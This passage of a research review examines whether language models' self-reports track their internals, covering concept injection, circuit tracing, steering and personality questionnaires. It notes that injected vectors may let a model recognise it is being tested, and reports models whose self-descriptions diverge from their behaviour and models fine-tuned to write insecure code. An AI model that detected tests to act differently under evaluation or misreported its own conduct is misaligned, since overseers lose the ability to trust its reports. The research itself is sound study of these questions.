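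The argument applies less directly to Claude, because showing that an open model can produce a similar pattern without introspection does not show that Claude does. Shiller acknowledges that outsiders cannot assess the most plausible candidates, and puts the burden on companies to show that their models are different. Some of the necessary tests would be easy for a company to run. Anthropic could publish the logit shifts on control questions, run Singh and colleagues' three-way test, and report how often the wrong guesses are related to the injected concept.

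### From artificial disturbances to ordinary computation

A model that detected every injected vector might still be unable to explain an ordinary decision. Normal processing does not produce an injected vector, and a model may notice it for that reason alone. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by an unexpected method, nothing had gone wrong inside it. A mechanism that responds to irregularities would have detected nothing, and the model could still have said that it carried the 1.

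The same applies to the professor's hint. A user who asks why the model answered "Hohokam" wants to know which of several normal influences was decisive. If Lederman and Mahowald are right that detecting an injection gives a model almost no information about what was injected, the ability to detect injections will not help it answer that question.

The experiments show that at least some answers about internal states can depend on those states, since Llama 8B could not have found the altered sentence 88% of the time from the text. This is evidence against the conclusion of Herrewijnen and colleagues, who argued from the way language models work that they have no access to the process behind their outputs. It does not establish that answers also depend on states that arise naturally, and Lindsey says it is unclear how his results transfer to more natural conditions.

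A model's ability to detect a disturbance also matters when it can't identify which concept researchers added. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that researchers have proposed adding vectors to a model's activations during safety tests to stop it from recognising that it is being tested. If the model notices the vector, it may work out that it is being tested anyway.

Experimenters could test states that a model produces naturally by transplanting activations between two normal conversations. They could record the model's activations while it reads a question that includes a professor's opinion, insert them at the matching points while it reads the same question without the opinion, and ask what influenced its answer. The model could not learn about the opinion from the text of the second question. If it mentioned an expert's opinion more often than it did after a transplant from a neutral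 version of the question, its explanation would depend on an internal state that arises in ordinary use.

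## Tracing the circuits behind answers and reports

An injection experiment can show that a model's answer depends on an internal state, but not how the model gets from the state to the answer. Researchers look for the steps in between by tracing circuits, the groups of connected components that produce a particular output. They can trace how the model produced an ordinary answer and compare that with the model's own explanation. Tracing a self-report can also show what the report depends on.

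### How circuit tracing works

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate what the neurons do. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. Researchers label features by reading the texts that activate them most.

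For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influenced the others. If aₛ is the activation of feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to a later feature t,

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention pattern constant to make this simple sum work. That pattern determines how much each position draws on earlier ones, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. They also add corrections for the transcoder's errors, so the substitute always gives the model's own output on that prompt. This match is therefore no evidence that the substitute and the model work in the same way.

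That evidence has to come from interventions on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph includes a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skips Texas. If the model uses the Texas step, changing it should change the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

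### How Claude added 36 and 59

The trace of 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. In the path for approximate size, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the path for last digits, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

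Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. Suppressing the features for the inputs' approximate size weakened the rest of that path but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the 6-and-9 feature spread the model's answers over a range of five numbers, as expected if the model still computed the rough size of the sum but not the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model has to predict the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

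Haiku's explanation described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers traced the 95 again within the conversation where it gave this explanation and found the same features, so the model had not switched methods. The explanation was partly right, because the model does look up the sum of the last digits in a memorised table, as many people do. But the trace showed no carrying. The tens digit seems to come from the approximate path, which is missing from the explanation.

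The researchers traced how the model produced the answer but not the explanation, so this experiment shows that the report was inaccurate but not what produced it. They suggest, plausibly, that the model was imitating explanations written by people. If so, the model should still say that it carried the 1 after someone suppresses the approximate path but leaves "95" in the text.

### A default "no"

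Other researchers have traced reports directly, using the question about injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. At their usual setting, the model detected about 39% of the injections and gave no false alarms.

The researchers found features late in the network that push the answer towards "no". These gate features are most active when there is no injection, and injecting a concept vector in either direction tends to suppress them. When the researchers injected a concept but held the top 200 gates at their normal levels, detections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to their suppressed levels in a run with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

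According to Macar and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" suppress the gates. These are features just after the point of injection that each respond to certain kinds of disturbance. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections in informal text. Switching off all the carriers connected to the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. But switching off the top-ranked carriers had only a modest effect on the model's answers, so the evidence for this stage is weaker than the evidence for the gates.

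A simple bias towards "yes" from the injection can't fully explain this model's detections. If detection depended on how far a vector pointed in one "yes" direction, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger it. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" also had almost no effect on detection.

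### Registering a disturbance and reporting it

A model that misses an injection may have failed to register it or failed to report it. Macar and colleagues suspected that training had taught models to deny having thoughts. They removed from Gemma's activations the direction that earlier research had linked to refusing requests. At a weaker injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

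Signal-detection theory offers a way to separate sensitivity from the tendency to say "yes". With H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve,

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

After the change, sensitivity was about 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8. The original model would have had the same sensitivity if its true false-alarm rate was about 0.12%, and at that rate a few hundred control trials could easily produce no false alarms. The whole improvement may therefore come from a lower threshold for reporting, with no change in what the network registers.

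Macar and colleagues then trained a single vector to improve the reports and added it to every run. It raised detections by 74.7 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same in every run, the rest of the network must already have been distinguishing altered runs from unaltered ones.

Preference training seems to do more than lower a threshold. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection, and its gates barely showed their usual pattern. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it claimed a detection 11.5 points *less* often with an injection than without one. After direct preference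 optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, it did so 9.8 points more often. (The negative figure may partly be due to the scoring, which counted incoherent replies as failures to detect.)

The researchers repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs of responses and got a difference of 14.4 points. Training the model to imitate only the better response in each pair gave −13.5, and shuffling which response counted as better gave 0.6. Data from any one subject area produced some of the ability. Nobody has explained why comparing responses has this effect, but the results mean that two models can differ in their reports because of a training choice that had nothing to do with self-reports.

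### Whether something changed, and where

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looks for the mechanism without using a transcoder, which might not reflect the model's own computation, or a language model to judge the replies. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or do nothing, and the model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word between 44% and 66% of the time, against 10% for a random choice among the labels. The models differed in how often they wrongly named a word when nothing had been injected, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 37% of those runs.

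The study traces these answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. In each model, a set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model names any word, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word it names. To separate these roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different word. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

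In another test, the router heads kept their outputs from an injected run while the gate heads returned to their normal outputs. The models then answered "none" much more often, although the router heads still carried information about the location. A denial is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing from the network. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models answered "none" to pursue a goal, so these denials have little to do with concealment in the ordinary sense.

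The study also argues that the models respond specifically to concepts rather than to any disturbance, because random vectors of the same length produced no more reports than no injection. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers selected the 300 concepts that the models located best out of a large vocabulary but did not select among the random vectors. These gate heads are different components from Macar's gates, despite the similar name. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma 3 27B, though they injected concepts much deeper in the network and did not ask the model to locate them.

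### Whether a decision and a report share a cause

Both of these circuits detect an artificial disturbance. Atkinson and colleagues instead asked whether the components that produce a choice also produce the report about it. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, for example between washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training showed the model which option to choose but never stated the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to estimate the weights.

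The model learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. Early in training, the weights inferred from its choices correlated at .82 with the intended weights, but at only .25 with the weights it reported. These correlations later rose to .92 and .83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights.

The two versions stored the preferences in different places. When the researchers removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, the later version's behaviour changed at a point five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough in the network for existing language machinery to use. In a separate experiment that supports this, a 14-billion-parameter model that could not report accurately became much better at it when the researchers trained only the first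 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They then built a test that doesn't require reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character, with one model built on the early version and the other on the late version. For each model, they scored how much each newly trained component contributed to its choices, then did the same for its reports. They measured shared structure by how closely the two lists of scores, treated as vectors, pointed in the same direction, using the same similarity formula as Lindsey's aquarium experiment.

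This similarity averaged .34 in the models that reported accurately and .08 in those that did not. The confidence interval for the difference was .16 to .36. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the others to recover the same share of the effect.

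The test can distinguish groups of models but can't reliably classify a single model. The accurate models' scores had a standard deviation of .26, so if they were roughly normally distributed, about one in six would fall below the average inaccurate model. The comparison is also confounded because all 32 accurate models came from one version and all 32 inaccurate ones from the other. The additional training could have increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

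Even a perfect test of shared structure would not prove that a report is about the decision. The model may store something like "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise" and use it both to choose a washing machine and to answer questions about Gregor Samsa. Unlike a plausible guess, the report would then depend on the same preference as the choice, but the model would not have observed itself choosing. This difference matters for questions such as whether a hint changed one particular answer, though it may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what the model will prefer.

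Shared structure doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their choices. If the reports had contained no information about the random weights, the correlations should have averaged close to zero, so these models' reports may well have depended on the preferences and reversed them. Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for the negative correlations. They also point to the opposite case, a model with little shared structure whose reports are accurate anyway, and suggest it might be a "correct confabulator".

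### What a model can put into words

If reports need information to be in the right place, it would help to know which of its internal contents a model can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. "Global workspace" refers to a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes widely available for reasoning and speech. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

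Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer they calculate how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer, and average this over many positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and decoding the result gives a ranked list of words. Unlike tools that translate activations into sentences, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers call the directions it picks out the J-space, which accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

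To test whether this small part matters for reports, they asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen concept for another by changing either the J-space part of the concept's vector or the rest of it, by equal amounts. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed the J-space part and in 5% when they changed the rest, although the J-space part carried only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Part of this difference follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

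A more informative test used passages of text. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so its report under this intervention was wrong about the language it would write. The model thus used one representation of the language to talk about the passage and something else to continue it.

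Some information enters the J-space only when it is needed to answer a question. Claude can break lines at the right width while continuing a text without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Changing those numbers changed its answer but not where it broke lines in the continuation task. An accurate answer about line length therefore doesn't describe the process that breaks the lines, even though both use the same underlying information.

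The lens also showed intermediate results as Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with the numbers 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in that order. If a model can report such results but not the operations that produce them, it resembles the people in Ericsson and Simon's account, who can report intermediate results but not how they retrieve a simple sum. That would fit the addition example, where Haiku's errors were about the method, but nobody has tested this explanation there.

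### What a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. On a varied set of prompts, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model, run without corrections, predicted the same next token as the model only half the time, though the test was harder because the researchers had left out prompts on which the model was very confident. A transcoder may also represent a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step paths and still give the right output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the fidelity of such substitutes among the field's open problems.

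Most of the work on reports uses small open models. Other groups have rebuilt the graph method for public use, but Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' features, lists versions only for models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters. Anthropic's own staff did the studies of Claude.

People also have to interpret a trace. They decide that a feature stands for "sums near 92", group similar features together, and leave out parts of the graph that seem unimportant. A trace is therefore another measurement whose validity they have to establish, like the psychiatrist's ratings that Cronbach and Meehl discussed.

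Interventions make the trace a better criterion than most. They can confirm that a step in the trace affects the answer, but it is much harder to show that a step missing from the trace did not occur. In the addition example, there is strong evidence that Haiku used approximate sizes, because changing the features that represent them had the predicted effects. The evidence is weaker that it did not also carry the 1, since a carrying step could be in the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to capture.

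## Self-ratings and questionnaires compared with internals and behaviour

Few users can trace an agent's circuits, but anyone can ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 or fill in a personality questionnaire. Researchers can correlate the scores with the model's activations and behaviour. Whether a correlation is evidence of validity depends on what else the two measures share.

### Traits and methods in one table

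Campbell and Fiske pointed out that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, they used a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows the correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Suppose researchers measure caution and confidence in 40 models with a questionnaire (Q), behaviour in a task (T) and a probe on activations (P). The invented numbers below are roughly what they should hope to find. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between different measures of the same trait are in bold.

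| | Q caution | Q confidence | T caution | T confidence | P caution | P confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q caution | (.95) | | | | | |
| Q confidence | .30 | (.94) | | | | |
| T caution | **.55** | .10 | (.80) | | | |
| T confidence | .08 | **.50** | .20 | (.78) | | |
| P caution | **.52** | .12 | **.58** | .11 | (.90) | |
| P confidence | .10 | **.48** | .09 | **.53** | .25 | (.88) |

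The bold values should be well above zero and should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method (.08 to .12 here). They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured the same way (.20 to .30). This last requirement is harder to meet, and Campbell and Fiske found that real data often fail it. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

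Suppose developers trained all 40 models to seem careful and competent, and the training worked better on some than on others. The models it worked on would score high on both the caution and confidence scales, and the correlation between the scales might rise from .30 to .85. A researcher who checked a new caution questionnaire against an older one might find a correlation of .80 and take it as evidence of validity, although both questionnaires measured the trained character. The researcher would need to measure confidence as well to find the .85 correlation and recognise the problem.

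Contreras found that models' self-descriptions on a scale of how well they adapt to and engage with users correlated at .53 with ratings by AI judges but only .18 with human ratings of the same models' behaviour. The models and the AI judges may share an idea of what a good assistant is like, which would inflate the first correlation. The evidence is weak, since the difference was only just significant (p = .04) and the sample had 25 models, but it is a reason not to validate self-reports against AI judges alone.

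### Ratings from 0 to 9

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) tested whether a model's ratings of its own state track that state during a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 40 ten-turn conversations with Llama 3.2 3B about everyday matters such as meal planning. At each turn, Martorell asked Llama to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. Llama never saw its earlier ratings.

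The numbers it printed were nearly useless, because it used only 1.1 to 3.9 different values on average, depending on the state. Martorell therefore calculated an expected rating from the probability P(i) that the model gave each digit i:

rating = Σᵢ i × P(i)

A model that gives 7 a probability of .6 and 8 a probability of .4 would print 7, but its expected rating is 7.4.

To build the happiness probe, Martorell had the model answer neutral questions, once under instructions that made it sound happy and once under instructions that made it sound sad. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave a direction, and the probe score measured how far the activations for the model's last reply lay along it. Martorell took this score before adding the rating question.

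The rank correlations between the expected ratings and the probe scores were .76 for interest, .68 for wellbeing, .51 for impulsivity and .40 for focus. Random directions gave correlations between −.11 and .17. For three of the four states, the correlation was already significant at the first turn, so a shared drift over the conversation cannot explain all of it. Steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations (as concept injection does), shifted all four ratings as predicted. The ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus changed by 1.5 to 3.2 points between the strongest negative and positive settings.

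Martorell defined introspection as a causal and informational link between the rating and the probe's direction, and concluded that the models could introspect and that their ratings could complement probes. But a general change in tone would also satisfy that definition. If steering towards "happy" makes every answer more positive, the happiness rating will rise, and so may the ratings of interest and focus. Random directions are a weak control for this. A better control is to check whether happiness ratings follow the happiness probe more closely than the interest probe, as Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires.

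Martorell also steered the model along one state's direction while asking it to rate another. In some cases, this increased the share of variation in the second state's rating that its own probe scores explained, by up to 30 percentage points. This suggests that a rating can depend on more than the state it names. For some states, ratings tracked probe scores more closely in larger Llama models, where the scores explained up to about 93% of the variation in ratings. The results held only partly in the Gemma and Qwen models.

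Asking for a rating might also change the state being rated. Martorell measured the state before adding the question, so we can't tell from the correlations whether this happened. If the question moved every score by the same amount, their order would stay the same, but a rating of 7 could describe a state that the question helped to create. *Don't Ask* found no strong evidence that the models it tested used their earlier activations when they rated themselves, so the case for introspection remains in doubt.

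### How stable questionnaire scores are

Personality questionnaires usually ask how far a person agrees with short statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The most common ones measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Contreras, who put each statement to the model in a new conversation, found that models' answers to a questionnaire were extremely stable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) kept the earlier questions and answers in view and shuffled the order of the statements 250 times. With random sampling turned off, answers to the same statement still had a standard deviation above 0.3 points, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

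This variation matters less for trait scores than for single answers. A Big Five trait in their questionnaire averages about nine statements, and if the errors were independent, averaging would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.1. But the errors may well not be independent, since one early answer can influence all the later ones. Some models are also steadier than others. *CAPE* (2025) reports that question order changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B but not those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

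*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' personality profiles were reproducible under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described an event. The agent system AutoGen shifted most, and its conscientiousness scores fell sharply in several locations. A developer who gave an agent a questionnaire in a blank conversation would not learn how it describes itself at work.

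Changing the format can remove the agreement. Contreras also wrote short scenarios with four possible responses to measure the same tendencies as the direct statements. The rankings of the 25 models on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067. Both formats are self-reports, so this disagreement does not depend on any measure of behaviour.

Self-reports can also stay stable while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters through long conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' self-ratings for the most strongly drawn characters rose by an average of 0.2 points, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the instruction format.

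### Whether the answers predict behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks that measure risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists would expect in people, compared with 50% by chance.

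These associations are a weak test. Within each model, scores varied only because the researchers changed the temperature, random seed and default system prompt. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when subjects differ little, and a model differs very little across these settings. The persona experiment by Han and colleagues avoids much of this problem. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy.

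Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked 11 models about specific intentions. For example, they asked whether a model intended to flip cards carefully in the card game it was about to play, rather than whether it was cautious in general. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, stated intentions and attitudes correlated with behaviour at .40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, close to the figure for people (about .47). Big Five scores predicted essentially none of the behaviour.

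Much of the agreement depended on the model being able to see its own answers.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (.59), but their behaviour was not (−.02). The questionnaire apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. For honesty, most of the relationship remained, so priming cannot fully explain it. Still, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across tasks when the conversations were separate.

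The oddest result concerns implicit bias, where models that stated a stronger intention to sort people without bias gave more stereotyped answers. The relationship is stable enough that it could help predict stereotyping, but a user who took the stated intentions at face value would draw the wrong conclusion about which models are more biased.

### The same intervention in a questionnaire and a task

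A questionnaire and a card game are different prompts, so they may put a model in different internal states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by adding the same vector, at the same strength, while a model answered a questionnaire and while it performed a task in a separate conversation. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task the model decided how many cards to flip, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon, with a growing reward and a growing risk of losing it. The two questionnaires covered risky activities and the Big Five personality traits.

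They extracted the vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families. Two methods used instructions to take or avoid risk in the task. Another two used no written description and compared the model's activations when it was inclined to flip many cards or few. Three used descriptions of a risk-taking person, and two used Big Five profiles that never mentioned risk. For each vector, the researchers measured

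effect = (score with vector added − score with vector subtracted) / SD of this difference for random vectors

and required an effect more than 3.5 above the random vectors' average. The table gives the median for each family.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
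| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions or profiles had a clear effect on self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and on behaviour in none of 40. Stronger doses did not change this pattern. Only task instructions affected both self-reports and behaviour, and much of their effect on behaviour came from cues such as "flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed the components of the vectors that represented such cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

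The vectors that moved behaviour and those that moved self-reports pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so the researchers could combine them. With B for a behaviour vector and S for a self-report vector, each of length 1, they rescaled and added

(1 − β)B + sβS

where β sets the balance and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model in that condition could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

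This is good evidence that self-description can change without a change in behaviour, and that a difference in prompting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It does not show how often the two diverge when nobody intervenes. The sources of the vectors also resemble the tests they affect, because a description of a thrill-seeker is much like a questionnaire item, and a record of card choices is the card task itself. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a form of shared method. When they removed the shortcuts they could identify, including a tendency to endorse the questionnaire's items, about two-thirds of the effects on self-reports remained.

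### What a gap between statement and behaviour means

Campbell and Fiske wrote that when two measures of a trait disagree, both may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Any of these could explain why a model's self-rating disagrees with its internals or behaviour, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that the model's answer is false.

Questionnaires designed for people are an obvious suspect. One Big Five item asks whether the respondent "is depressed, blue", which is hard to apply to a language model. But when Tosato and colleagues replaced such items with descriptions of a model's behaviour, the answers were just as unstable. The gap that Contreras found also involved items written for language models. Measurement error does limit any such correlation, since the highest one can expect between two measures is

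√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For guardedness, meaning how readily a model refuses or hedges, this ceiling was about .78, but the observed correlation was −.14. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, or 71% of its ceiling.

Self-ratings are also hard to compare across models, and better questionnaire items would not solve this. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. But Claude had not seen the other models' behaviour or been told what a 4 out of 5 should mean. Its rating could be reasonable by its own standard and still put it in the wrong place in a ranking. Comparing one model's reports before and after a change avoids this problem.

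The two-construct explanation fits the risk experiments best. Questionnaires seem to measure how a model describes the character it presents, which is real and often stable but has little influence on how many cards the model flips. The tasks also did not measure a single tendency to take risks. Vectors from a model's choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so a model that flips many cards may not pump the balloon very far. People's risk-taking also varies between areas of life, although a general tendency explains part of it. If these models have no such general tendency, a questionnaire's single score for it is misleading even when the model answers honestly.

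Some statements are false whichever construct a questionnaire measures. "I run the tests before I report a fix" makes a definite prediction that a developer can check against the agent's logs. A cautious card game does not refute "I see myself as adventurous", because that statement makes no definite prediction about the game. Stated intentions, even specific ones, also differ from claims about past behaviour. A model that says it intends to avoid bias and then gives stereotyped answers may have failed to do what it intended. If it then says those answers were unbiased, it has made a false report.

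## Training models to describe their own workings

Developers can train a model to describe itself more accurately if they have correct answers to train it on. In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed starting by training a model on questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, hoping that its accuracy would carry over to questions nobody can check. They wanted the answers to rest on the model's assessment of its own state rather than on imitation of human writing.

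A training score can't distinguish between those two possibilities because it only measures agreement with an answer key. The meaning of a good score therefore depends on where the key came from.

### Tendencies that researchers planted

Researchers can be sure of a fact about a model if they made it true themselves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them further, on a small set of examples that showed a behaviour but never described it. When asked about themselves, the models often described the behaviour correctly. Macar and colleagues cite a model that had trained on insecure code and could state, "The code I write is insecure."

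Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments but adjusted only one layer of each model, in the simplest available way. One model learned to prefer a gamble to a smaller guaranteed reward, and another learned to write code with security flaws. Others learned a game in which they had to get a person to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves or revealing the aim. After training, the gambling model described its new tendency in 100% of its answers and the coding model in 85%. The game models did so in 66% of answers for one target word and 56% for another.

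Adding a single fixed vector to the original model's activations worked about as well as the fine-tuning (100%, 87%, 66% and 61%). A planted tendency may therefore resemble a permanent concept injection, and Macar and colleagues suspect that the two involve related mechanisms. A vector that makes risk more prominent in everything the model computes could lead it to choose gambles and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The vector would then cause both the behaviour and the report, so the report would be grounded even though the model need not have observed its own choices.

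The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues used one in place of the other, only 10% to 22% of answers described the relevant tendency. This is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning would switch on a general capacity for self-description.

The result on risk contrasts with the card-game experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, in which vectors taken from a model's own choices strongly changed its behaviour but hardly changed its self-reports. The difference may come from the training examples. A choice between a sure reward and a 50% chance of a larger one is plainly about risk, whereas the number of cards a model flips may have no connection to the word "risk".

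### Planted decision weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted preferences that are much harder to describe in a single word. They gave each of 100 characters random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, which differed in attributes such as ceiling height. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. Atkinson and colleagues later used much the same design.

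To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had each model make 5,000 new choices and inferred its weights from them. The inferred weights correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the inferred ones at .54 and .50. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were .10 and −.01, so general knowledge of what people want in a condo does not explain the result.

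Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. GPT-4o's reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%.

Report training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. The researchers asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and again compared the stated weights with those implied by the choices. The training raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

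This is the kind of transfer that Perez and Long hoped for, but the experiment lacks an important control. A model has to use general knowledge to guess what Jean Valjean would like, and another model could make much the same guess. The training may only have taught the models to express such guesses as numbers on the right scale. One could check this by comparing GPT-4o's reports with GPT-4o-mini's choices, and vice versa. If each model's reports matched the other's choices as closely as they matched its own, the improvement would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

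A model can't get random weights from general knowledge, but it could recall them as a stored fact about Macbeth. The shared structure between decisions and reports does not rule this out either. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may have produced accurate reports as a side effect, without any introspection. In that case, if something unusual in one prompt led the model to choose a certain condo, it would recite Macbeth's usual preferences and so give the wrong reason.

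### Answers from interpretability tools

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran standard interpretability methods on a target model and fine-tuned explainer models to predict the results. These results were facts about the target that nobody had planted. An explainer could be a copy of the target or a different model.

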